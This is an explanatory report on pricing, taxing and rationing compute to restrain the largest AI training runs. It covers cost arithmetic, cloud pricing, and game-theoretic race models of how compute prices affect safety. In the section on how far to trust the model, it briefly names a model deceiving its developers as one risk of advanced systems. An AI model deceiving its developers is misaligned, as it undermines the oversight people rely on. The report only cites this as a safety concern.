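# Pricing and rationing computing power to make the largest AI training runs more expensive

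## How large training runs are paid for

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind need very large amounts of computing power (compute) to train large AI models. Some researchers have proposed that governments restrain the largest projects by taxing compute at a rate that rises with the size of the project, by rationing it, or by making developers buy permits for it. No government appears to charge by the size of a training run today, though some tax the electricity that data centres use, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips.

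Compute attracts attention as a policy tool because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that sellers can refuse to supply a customer, that anyone with access to the records can count the operations, and that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them. The paper lists changing the overall pace of AI progress as one thing governments could try to do with compute, and warns that better algorithms and evasion could undo the effect. Whether a higher price would constrain the largest runs depends on what a run costs and who pays for the chips.

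### What a training run consumes

A modern AI model is a neural network made up of billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. In a training run, software feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this trillions of times in a stage called pretraining. In a second stage, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and the compute for it is a separate expense.

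Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A network that uses 500 billion parameters on each token and trains on 33 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and by the useful operations each performed per second also gives the total.

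Engineers who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about what to include in the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the training of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had learned. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded attempts and generating synthetic data, but would exempt work that only reduces risks to society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers to count only the final training from end to end. The two totals can differ widely, and the difference matters much more once the total is taxed.

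### From FLOP to dollars

Chips do not reach their rated speed in practice, because part of the time goes on moving data between memory and other chips. The share of the rated speed that does useful work is the utilisation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a rating of just under 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. At 40 percent utilisation it delivers about 4 × 10^14. With a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run follows in three steps:

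- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = 69.4 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million × $2 = $139 million

A developer would pay the same to use 32,000 chips for 90 days as to use 96,000 for 30 days. If utilisation falls to 30 percent, the bill rises to $185 million.

Two dollars an hour is a reasonable price for 2026. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. *The Great GPU Shortage*, which it published, puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The same run would cost $118 million at the October price and $163 million at the March price.

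Newer chips cost more per hour but do more computation in that time. Nvidia trained a model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips at about 1.06 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 26 million chip-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $5.45 per chip-hour in November 2026 for a group of recent chips that includes close relatives of the GB300. At that price the run would cost $143 million, almost exactly the H100 figure. This is a rough check, since the group also contains quite different chips. Speed also varies with the length of the training passages. In Nvidia's tests it fell from 1,258 to 883 trillion operations per second as they grew from 8,000 tokens to a million. Chips also run faster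 on shorter, less precise numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers takes about as many operations but fewer chip-hours, so a tax per chip-hour would favour it, while a uniform tax per FLOP would charge about the same amount even though the run costs less.

A run of this size is a small part of what a large developer spends on compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $139 million run is 1.4 percent of that. A 50 percent tax on the run would add about $69 million, less than one percent of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to experiments and inference. Taxing those as well would reach far more money, but the tax would no longer single out the largest runs.

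### How large the largest runs are

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of four to six). At the prices above, Grok 4's run would cost $694 million. After another year of fivefold growth, the largest run would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and cost $3.5 billion, if the cost per operation stays the same.

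There is little public evidence about the closed models of 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Without the run's duration and speed, the chip count gives only a loose estimate of its total computation. At the GB300 rate, 100,000 chips would perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days and 8 × 10^26 in 90.

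Anthropic has been more forthcoming. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov argued in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's biggest models probably used more. Training compute does not always rise from one model to the next. OpenAI used less for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total, including experiments, was probably higher.

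### How clouds price and ration compute

A customer who wants chips at once pays the on-demand rate. Google lists this at about $11.06 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), while small marketplaces start at $1.38. Customers can also reserve chips for a fixed period. Amazon's prepaid "Capacity Blocks" cost $5.97 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The big clouds offer discounts to customers who commit for a year or more.

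The largest deals run for four or five years. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers dominate this part of the market, with contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power roughly 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 chips. These contracts appeal to sellers because each one replaces dozens of smaller sales, and a cloud company can borrow against the income.

Computing power is rationed by availability and quotas as well as by price. Cloud providers seldom change their on-demand rates, so chips sell out when demand jumps, as all types did in early 2026. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 older Nvidia chips had none left. The big cloud providers also set account quotas, which cap the number of chips a customer may run until the provider approves more. Scarce capacity thus tends to go to customers who signed early and for the longest terms, usually the largest developers.

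Buyers usually pay less per unit of computing power when they buy more and commit for longer. The drop from $11.06 on demand to $5.97 prepaid to $2.35 on a one-year contract overstates the discount, because the prices come from different sellers and months, and because a small customer on a marketplace can pay less than any of them, though rarely for thousands of chips wired together. Prices for the five-year deals are mostly private. A graduated charge, whose rate rises with the size of the training run, would reverse the practice of giving discounts for volume.

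### Rented, leased and owned chips

"Renting" covers several different arrangements. A startup may rent eight chips by the hour. A large developer may lease an entire cluster for five years, help design it and run its own software on the bare machines. Sometimes a big cloud company leases the cluster and resells the capacity to the developer. Other developers train on chips that their parent company owns.

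Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025, in units of one H100:

| Developer | Median estimate | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | rents nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | parent company's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | parent company's fleet |
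| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX's data centres |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the Google DeepMind figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Even so, OpenAI's fleet could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Several of them sell compute to developers they compete with. Google and Microsoft build their own models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while it trains models of its own.

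A tax on cloud invoices would reach Anthropic but miss much of the computing Google does on its own chips, because no sale takes place when an owner starts a run. To cover those runs, a government would have to tax the use itself. Owners still have to pay for the chips. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.14 an hour before electricity, staff and interest.

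### Taxes, quotas and permits

The marginal cost of a training run is the cost of making it slightly larger. For a developer that rents chips by the hour, this is the hourly price. A developer with a five-year lease has already committed the money, so its marginal cost is what the chips could have earned in another use, such as serving customers.

A corrective tax, also called Pigouvian after the economist Arthur Pigou, has a rate equal to the harm that one more unit does to people outside the transaction, so the buyer takes that harm into account. Such a tax is hard to set for training compute because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from an extra 10^25 FLOP, or of how that harm changes with the size of the run.

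A tax schedule can have a kink, where the rate on further units rises, or a notch, where crossing a threshold makes the whole bill jump. A quota fixes how much computing power a customer, country or use may have. Tradable permits fix the total and let firms buy and sell shares of it.

Suppose three developers plan runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and computing costs $13.9 million per 10^25 FLOP. A flat tax charges $4 million per 10^25 FLOP. A graduated tax charges nothing up to 10^26 FLOP and $6.1 million per 10^25 FLOP above that. If no developer changes its plans, each tax raises $244 million.

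| Planned run | Cost before tax | Flat tax | Graduated tax | Quota of 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $13.9m | $4m (29%) | none | no effect |
| 10^26 | $139m | $40m (29%) | none | no effect |
| 5 × 10^26 | $694m | $200m (29%) | $244m (35%) | run must shrink by 40% |

The flat tax raises most of its revenue from the largest run because that run uses most of the compute, but it doesn't change the relative cost of large and small runs. The graduated tax makes only the largest run more expensive, raising its marginal cost from $13.9 million to $20 million per 10^25 FLOP, compared with $17.9 million under the flat tax. Neither tax guarantees a smaller run, because a developer that expects a big enough return will pay it.

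The quota guarantees a limit on the size of the run if the government can enforce it, but it brings in no revenue. Its severity is measured by the shadow price, which is what one more unit of computing power would be worth to the developer that cannot buy it. If that is $25 million per 10^25 FLOP, a tax of about $11 million would have held the run to the same size. To set that tax correctly, the government would need to know how much the developer values computing power. It can set a quota without knowing this, but the quota may turn out far more costly than anyone intended.

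A notch is a fixed fee on any run above a threshold. A $100 million fee on runs above 10^26 FLOP adds 65 percent to the cost of a run 10 percent over the threshold, but only 14 percent to the cost of the largest. Many developers would stop just short of the threshold, while those far above it would have little reason to shrink their runs. Permits have a different weakness, because a cap on total computing power does not limit any single run, and the richest developer can buy the other developers' permits.

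Even at its highest rate, the graduated tax would be smaller than some current cloud discounts. That rate, $6.1 million per 10^25 FLOP, comes to 88 cents per H100-hour. A developer with a contract at $2.35 per H100-hour would pay $3.23 for the most heavily taxed part of its run, a little over half of what Amazon charges for a prepaid block.

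## Whether more expensive compute makes an AI race safer: a formal model

A tax on compute may not make AI models safer, because developers also use compute to test models for dangerous behaviour and train them out of it. They may do less of this work if compute becomes more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a game-theoretic model of this choice, in which a higher price sometimes lowers the risk of disaster and sometimes raises it. When developers are identical, the direction depends on how much harder systems become to make safe as they become more capable.

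### How the model works

Two or more developers compete to build a powerful AI system. They all move at once. Each buys compute at a price r per unit and puts x units into performance and y units into safety. Two production functions turn the compute into results:

- performance: p = B × x^β
- safety: s = A × y^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute, so with β = 0.5 a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because the measured performance of neural networks tends to follow it. They had much less evidence that safety follows it too, and cite two studies in which scores on some safety benchmarks improved with scale in a similar way.

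The last exponent, θ (theta), sets how strongly safety trades off against performance. At θ = 1, doubling a system's performance halves s for the same amount of safety compute. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety, and below zero, a more capable system is easier to make safe. Self-driving cars may be near the low end of this range, since hardly anyone would buy a car that drove well but wasn't safe.

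The quantity s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, which correspond to a probability of s/(1 + s). For example, odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 90 percent.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of everyone's performance added together. A developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost d. Writing σ for the probability of no disaster, each developer maximises

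u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (x + y).

This payoff belongs to the paper's base case, where any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or not. σ is then the product of the developers' individual probabilities, so two developers at 90 percent each give a σ of 81 percent. In the alternative case, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and σ is the average of the individual probabilities, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. Two developers at 90 percent then give a σ of 90 percent, and a developer's expected prize depends only on its own safety. The choice between the two cases matters a lot once developers differ, because a careless loser can cause a disaster only in the base case.

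### When a higher price helps

Substituting the first production function into the second gives

s = (A / B^θ) × y^α × x^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Cutting compute means c is less than one, so the odds improve only if the exponent is negative, which requires θ > α/β. Jensen and colleagues' first result is that, when the developers are identical, a higher price makes the race safer if θ exceeds α/β and otherwise does not. (The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but the algebra supports this version.) Above the threshold, cutting both kinds of spending in proportion improves safety because the cut to performance spending helps more than the cut to safety spending hurts.

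Take α = β = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1, and suppose every developer halves all its compute.

- At θ = 1.5 the exponent is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and 0.5^(−0.25) = 1.19. The odds of safety rise by 19 percent.
- At θ = 0.5 the exponent is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and 0.5^0.25 = 0.84. The odds fall by 16 percent.

For two developers who start at 9 to 1, the chance of a disaster falls from 19 percent to 16.4 percent in the steep case and rises to 22 percent in the shallow case.

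Doubling the price of compute differs slightly from halving compute, because developers would also change how they split it between safety and performance. A developer whose system has become safer gains less from further safety work and moves some compute to performance, and the reverse happens when safety gets worse. The size of this effect can be calculated from the model's first-order conditions, the equations that hold when no developer can gain from a small change in its spending. With two developers, starting odds of 9 to 1 and a disaster cost of half the prize, doubling the price raises the odds by about 7 percent at θ = 1.5 and lowers them by about 11 percent at θ = 0.5.

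| Change in each developer's odds of safety | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute halved | −16% | 0 | +19% |
| Price doubled, developers adjust their mix | −11% | 0 | +7% |
| Only performance compute halved | +19% | +41% | +68% |

A realistic tax would less than double the price. The 88 cents an hour in the earlier example adds 37 percent to a contract price of $2.35 an hour. If every developer paid that on all its compute, the odds would rise by about 3 percent or fall by about 5 percent, under the same assumptions.

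If developers cut only their performance spending (bottom row of the table), safety improves for any θ above zero, and by much more. This suggests that a charge on capability work alone would be far better than a charge on all compute, which fits the exemption for safety work that Casper and colleagues propose. But someone would have to distinguish capability work from safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a study of how one laboratory divides its compute, Gan (2026) points out that this is harder than distinguishing training from inference. Genuine safety research can also advance capabilities, and developers would have a strong incentive to label their experiments as safety research.

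### Different prices for different developers

Cloud companies already give some customers better terms, so Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens if a government or supplier can set a separate price for each developer.

Subsidising one developer's compute while its rival's price stays the same usually makes the race less safe at first, unless θ is low. But as the subsidised price approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches one. The rival can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer has little to gain from more performance and spends its nearly free compute on safety. This result assumes that a disaster would harm the developers beyond the loss of the prize, and that the prize has a fixed size. If a more capable system were worth more to its owner even without a rival, the subsidised developer would keep improving performance and, according to the paper, the result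 would no longer strictly hold.

The best use of a smaller subsidy depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster. In one set of simulations, one developer is twice as productive at performance as the other, and a subsidy halves the price for whoever receives it. When any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better at low θ and helping the stronger one is better at high θ. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1. θ matters because at low values both developers are willing to spend on safety, and a wider gap would push the weaker one to neglect it. At high values both are reluctant to spend on safety, and a wider gap at least eases the competitive pressure on the stronger developer, which can then be more careful. In these simulations, helping only the stronger developer is the best policy when θ is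 moderately high, and subsidising nobody is best when θ is higher still.

The model gives only partial support for helping the more safety-conscious developer. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive, meaning that A is low. In their example, the true value of A is 10, and one developer knows this while the other thinks it is higher. If the second developer is overconfident enough, helping the first is better, but only in the version where the winner alone can cause a disaster. When their beliefs are closer, subsidizing the first developer can make the race more dangerous.

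An appendix instead defines a safety-conscious developer as one that expects greater losses from a disaster. Under that definition, it is often better to help the less worried developer, because that developer reacts to competition by cutting safety. Subsidizing its cautious rival makes it cut more, whereas subsidizing it eases the pressure to cut, and the cautious developer doesn't respond by becoming reckless.

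### A charge that falls on the leader

A graduated charge would raise the price most for whoever trains the largest models. Jensen and colleagues study subsidies, not graduated charges, so what follows is an inference from their model and not one of their findings.

The cleanest case to look at is θ = α/β, where a price rise for everyone has no effect on safety. Any change must then come from the narrower lead. Take α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, a disaster cost of half the prize, and a leader twice as productive as the follower (A = 20, with B = 2 for the leader and 1 for the follower). Any developer can cause a disaster. Solving the first-order conditions gives:

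| Prices | Leader's chance of winning | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63% | 16.4% |
| Leader pays double | 56% | 16.8% |
| Follower pays double | 70% | 15.7% |

Charging the leader makes the race closer and slightly more dangerous. Extra performance changes the odds of winning most when the two developers are nearly level, so the leader moves compute from safety to performance, and its odds of safety drop from 9.4 to 8.8. The follower becomes a little safer, but not enough to compensate.

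The effect is small, less than half a percentage point for a doubled price, and its size depends on the parameter values. Its direction still counts against graduated pricing. The simulations with subsidies suggest the same for moderately high θ. If a lower price for the stronger developer improves safety there, a higher price probably harms it. When θ is very high, the conclusion may reverse, because buying less compute then improves safety so much that it can outweigh the harm from a closer race. A steep trade-off is therefore the main reason to make compute more expensive, but it also makes narrowing the lead harmful. Which effect is larger depends on how steep the trade-off is.

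A charge based on the size of training runs might also miss the leader, because the leader in the formal model is whoever has the best performance, which need not come from the largest run. By Anthropic's figures, a charge starting at 10^26 FLOP would not have applied to most of the company's 2026 models.

### How far to trust the model

The formal model's weakest point is θ, which nobody has measured even though the sign of the main result depends on it. Jensen and colleagues offer one hint, a study that found that training models to be helpful and to be harmless scaled similarly with the number of parameters. They take this as a case where cheaper compute might improve safety. But declining to give harmful answers is only one part of safety, and θ could be much higher for the risks people worry about in more advanced systems, such as a model deceiving its developers. θ could also change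 as systems improve, but the formal model holds it constant.

Compute is the only input in the model. The paper defends this partly by arguing that developers can adjust their stock of machines faster than their staff. But if chips became more expensive, a developer could hire more researchers to find better algorithms, or pay for better data, and its performance would then fall by less than the model predicts. Safety work may need people more than chips. If so, a compute price would barely affect it, and the bottom row of the first table would be a better guide than the top row.

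The model also assumes that the number of developers stays the same at any price. A real charge could drive a developer out of the race, or protect small developers and bring more of them in. Jensen and colleagues warn that their model probably doesn't work well for cases in which a developer would rather produce nothing.

Most of the results come from a computer search, not from proofs. The program computes each developer's best response to the others' last move, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. The paper accepts a claim if it held for every set of parameter values tried, and notes that such claims are not strict mathematical results. The first result is better supported, since the scaling algebra explains it and the first-order conditions agree with it in the examples above. The claims about who should get a subsidy depend much more on the search.

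### What later race models add

The race models of 2026 mostly deal with the speed of development and the number of competitors, but several bear on prices. The most relevant is *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. Their effect on the risk of catastrophe, given that someone succeeds, changes sign at a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that when there are few firms, they can use extra resources to increase both safety and capability. Dziuda says there that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them.

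A price rise reduces how much compute a given budget can buy, so both models imply that more expensive compute has no guaranteed effect on safety. The effect depends on technology, represented by θ, in Jensen and colleagues' model, and on the number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If both models are right, a government would need to know θ and the number of firms to predict how a compute tax would affect safety.

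The number of firms matters even more in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026). Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, but a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by enough. Three laboratories acting as one would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 percentage points, which equals the monthly discount rate. A laboratory in a three-way race requires a cut of about 8.3 points, of which 0.75 come from impatience and from ignoring the danger to the other two, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the market. The required cut is 5.0 points with two laboratories and 10.6 with four.

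In Gan's calibration, three racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while two put in 11 percent and face 53 percent. A charge on compute might therefore improve safety more by driving one of three developers out of the race than by changing what the others spend, though this is again an inference, since the model has no compute price. The calibration is illustrative rather than a forecast, and the 75 percent is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that adding a laboratory does not by itself add danger. If each laboratory brings its own fixed danger, the share of compute going to capability research can fall as laboratories join, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

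Gan also considers the case where one laboratory slows down alone, which resembles a charge that only one developer pays. If it cuts capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same rule to all three. Slowing one laboratory helps here, unlike in the example with θ = 1 above. One reason is that Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety, so the rivals cannot cut safety to catch up. Another is that his laboratories start level, so there is no lead to narrow.

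*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on international rivalry, does model a leader and a follower, and in that model narrowing the gap between them can do harm. Two domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a limit on the models used for research, reduce the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance of one. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when its systems are already very capable, so the follower catches up at a dangerous level of capability. A charge that rose steeply with the size of the training run could also slow the leader late if only the leading country imposed it. Rules that spread the delay more evenly have less of this problem.

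Whether a close follower is dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it comes only from the most advanced firm, and grows as that firm's capability moves ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. A follower that catches up adds no danger until it pushes the frontier further. When the hazard is high enough, the leader voluntarily pauses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. When the hazard is low, both firms race. Because development costs nothing in this model, it can't show how a tax would affect firms' choice between racing and pausing. It does suggest that slowing the leader would give the safety threshold more time to rise, at least until the follower drew level.

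An earlier model by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less reassuring about close races. It assumes that a rival's progress doesn't reduce the proportional gain in profit from further development, so the last firm still developing goes at least as far as a monopolist would. This assumed effect is similar to the pressure on the leader that Jensen and colleagues derive from their model.

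*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little evidence from human behaviour. In its laboratory game, participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and their taste for risk did not fully explain this. If developers behave like this, a charge on the leader could make the follower more careful and the leader less careful. Jensen and colleagues' model includes both reactions, and the leader's is stronger in the worked example. However, a game played by volunteers cannot show which would be stronger among companies spending billions of dollars on compute.

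## A charge that rises with the size of the training run

The idea of a graduated charge on training runs dates back at least to the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Brian Slesinsky's suggestion of a small tax on each call to a language model. Mowshowitz objected that a tax on use would push developers to train the most powerful model they could, so that each taxed call was worth more. He wanted to tax training instead, with a tax that rose faster than the model's size, compute and data, so that doubling a run would more than double the tax on it.

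Mowshowitz gave no rates and didn't say how to combine his three measures. The measures overlap, because a charge on compute alone would already rise with the other two. He thought training would be easier to police than use, partly because an inspector who finds a model in service can ask whether its developer paid the charge.

Sammet and Wale went further and wrote down a formula, in a paper for an AI governance hackathon run by the research group Apart Research. They called the idea "data taxation". The tax depends on how many parameters the model has, how much data the developer trains it on and what kind of data it is, with an exemption for small models. In their simplest example, without the exemption, it comes to

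tax = k × parameters × bytes of training data.

They chose k so that the tax on the model behind ChatGPT would be $1 billion. If that model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 45 terabytes of text, k is 10^9 ÷ (1.75 × 10^11 × 4.5 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^−16 dollars. They estimate that this tax is 200 times the cost of the training run, while the tax on a small model that detects skin cancer would be very low.

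The tax depends heavily on what counts as training data. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, puts the training set of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at about 240 billion distinct tokens. At four bytes per token, that is roughly one terabyte, which lowers the tax from $1 billion to $21 million.

Parameters times data is also roughly proportional to compute. Apart from the exemption, the formula therefore charges every run about the same amount per FLOP, which makes it closer to a flat compute tax than to what Mowshowitz wanted. Sammet and Wale considered and rejected steeper versions. Suppose the government sets the fee for a dangerous model at $1 trillion, and someone then finds a way to build an equally capable model with half the parameters. A linear fee would drop to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but an exponential fee could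 shrink by a factor of a million. A steep schedule therefore works only if the government knows quite precisely how large a dangerous model has to be.

### The first model at a new level

A commenter on Sammet and Wale's paper raised another objection, that the first company to reach a new level of AI capability creates most of the danger and the companies that follow add much less. A carbon tax makes sense because 1,000 motorists do about 1,000 times the harm of one. But once GPT-5 exists, the commenter argued, charging $1 billion to train something like the original ChatGPT does nothing for safety.

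The commenter suggested tying the tax to the current frontier. For example, the developer of any new model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the most advanced one would pay a levy proportional to how far the model exceeded that threshold. The threshold would rise as models grew, so developers catching up from far behind would pay nothing.

The objection is strongest if the danger lies in pushing the frontier forward, and weaker for misuse, since each additional company with a capable model could lose control of it or sell access carelessly. The commenter also doubted that a tax was the right tool, because probably fewer than five firms had a realistic chance of winning the race and no more than about 20 could advance AI meaningfully. With so few firms, a government could simply require permission for each run.

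### A government tax or a cloud tariff

The same schedule could take the legal form of a tax or a tariff. Under a tax, the developer would declare the total FLOP of each run and pay the government. Under a tariff, the cloud company would raise its hourly price once a customer had used a certain amount of time on chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one run.

A cloud company can easily count chips and hours, but it may not know how many useful operations the chips performed. A threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 347 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilisation, or 161,000 chips running for 90 days. On Nvidia's newer GB300s, at the speed Nvidia reported, it is 131 million chip-hours. The tariff would therefore need a separate chip-hour threshold for each type of chip. It would also apply to large clusters that serve customers, unless the cloud company could tell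 inference from training.

A tariff leaves the extra money with the cloud company and, like a tax on cloud invoices, misses developers who own their chips. A tax can also cover developers' use of their own chips, but Faivre and Cen note that it would then have to be an amount per unit of computing power, since internal use has no sale price. They add that the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate.

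Competition law makes it hard for the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute to agree on a tariff among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act makes price-fixing between competitors a crime, and courts condemn it whether or not the price was reasonable. Good intentions are not a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging unsafe work. European Union law also bans price-fixing, and its exemption for agreements that benefit consumers would be hard to claim for a plan to charge customers more.

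A cloud company may set a graduated tariff on its own, but its largest customers could then move to a competitor. A law requiring all cloud companies to charge the tariff would remove that problem, and the companies would not need to agree on prices among themselves.

### How much a surcharge would shrink a run

The effect of a surcharge depends on what a larger run is worth to the developer. Suppose that each doubling of training compute is worth $1 billion, whatever the starting size, and that 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million. If C is the size of the run in units of 10^26 FLOP, its value grows as $1 billion × log2(C). The value of one more unit is the derivative of this, $1,443 million ÷ C. The developer enlarges the run until one more unit is worth only what it costs:

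1,443 ÷ C = 139, so C = 10.4.

Without a charge, the developer trains at 10.4 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $1.44 billion.

A 100 percent surcharge on compute above 5 × 10^26 FLOP would raise the price of each further 10^26 FLOP to $278 million. The developer would then choose a run of 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, half the original size. The surcharge would apply only to the last 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP and raise just $26 million. With a 200 percent surcharge, the same calculation gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but no surcharge applies below the threshold, so the developer would stop at exactly 5 × 10^26 FLOP and pay no surcharge. Any surcharge above 108 percent would have the same result.

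A notch is a fixed fee for crossing a threshold. Going from 5 to 10.4 units brings the developer $1,054 million in value and costs $748 million in compute, a gain of $306 million. The developer will therefore pay any fee below $306 million and train at the original size, but will stop at the threshold if the fee is higher. A $250 million fee would raise nearly ten times as much money as the 100 percent surcharge without shrinking the run.

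All these results change with the assumed value of scale:

| Value of a doubling | No charge | 100% surcharge | 200% surcharge | Fee needed to stop the run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $0.5m |
| $1bn | 10.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | $306m |
| $2bn | 20.8 | 10.4 | 6.9 | $1.9bn |
| $5bn | 51.9 | 25.9 | 17.3 | $10.4bn |

Run sizes are in units of 10^26 FLOP. The surcharge works better than the fee when the government's estimate is wrong. A fee of $306 million is just enough at $1 billion per doubling but has no effect at $2 billion, whereas a 100 percent surcharge still halves the larger run.

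Real values are private, but past runs allow a rough guess. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was the size at which more compute stopped being worth its cost, a doubling was worth about $480 million to xAI at these prices. The true figure may be higher, because a shortage of chips or time could have limited the run's size.

The halving also depends on every doubling of the run's size being worth the same to the developer. If each doubling is worth about 30 percent less than the one before, doubling the price shrinks a run well above the threshold by 37 percent. If each is worth 23 percent more than the one before, the run shrinks by 63 percent. A developer that expects to lose the market unless it matches a rival might hardly shrink its run until the charge made the whole project unprofitable.

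### Where to put the threshold

Existing laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, though they impose duties instead of charges. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, the European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and a California law in force since January 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers models that pass 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. It separately covers models that learn from the outputs of such a model.

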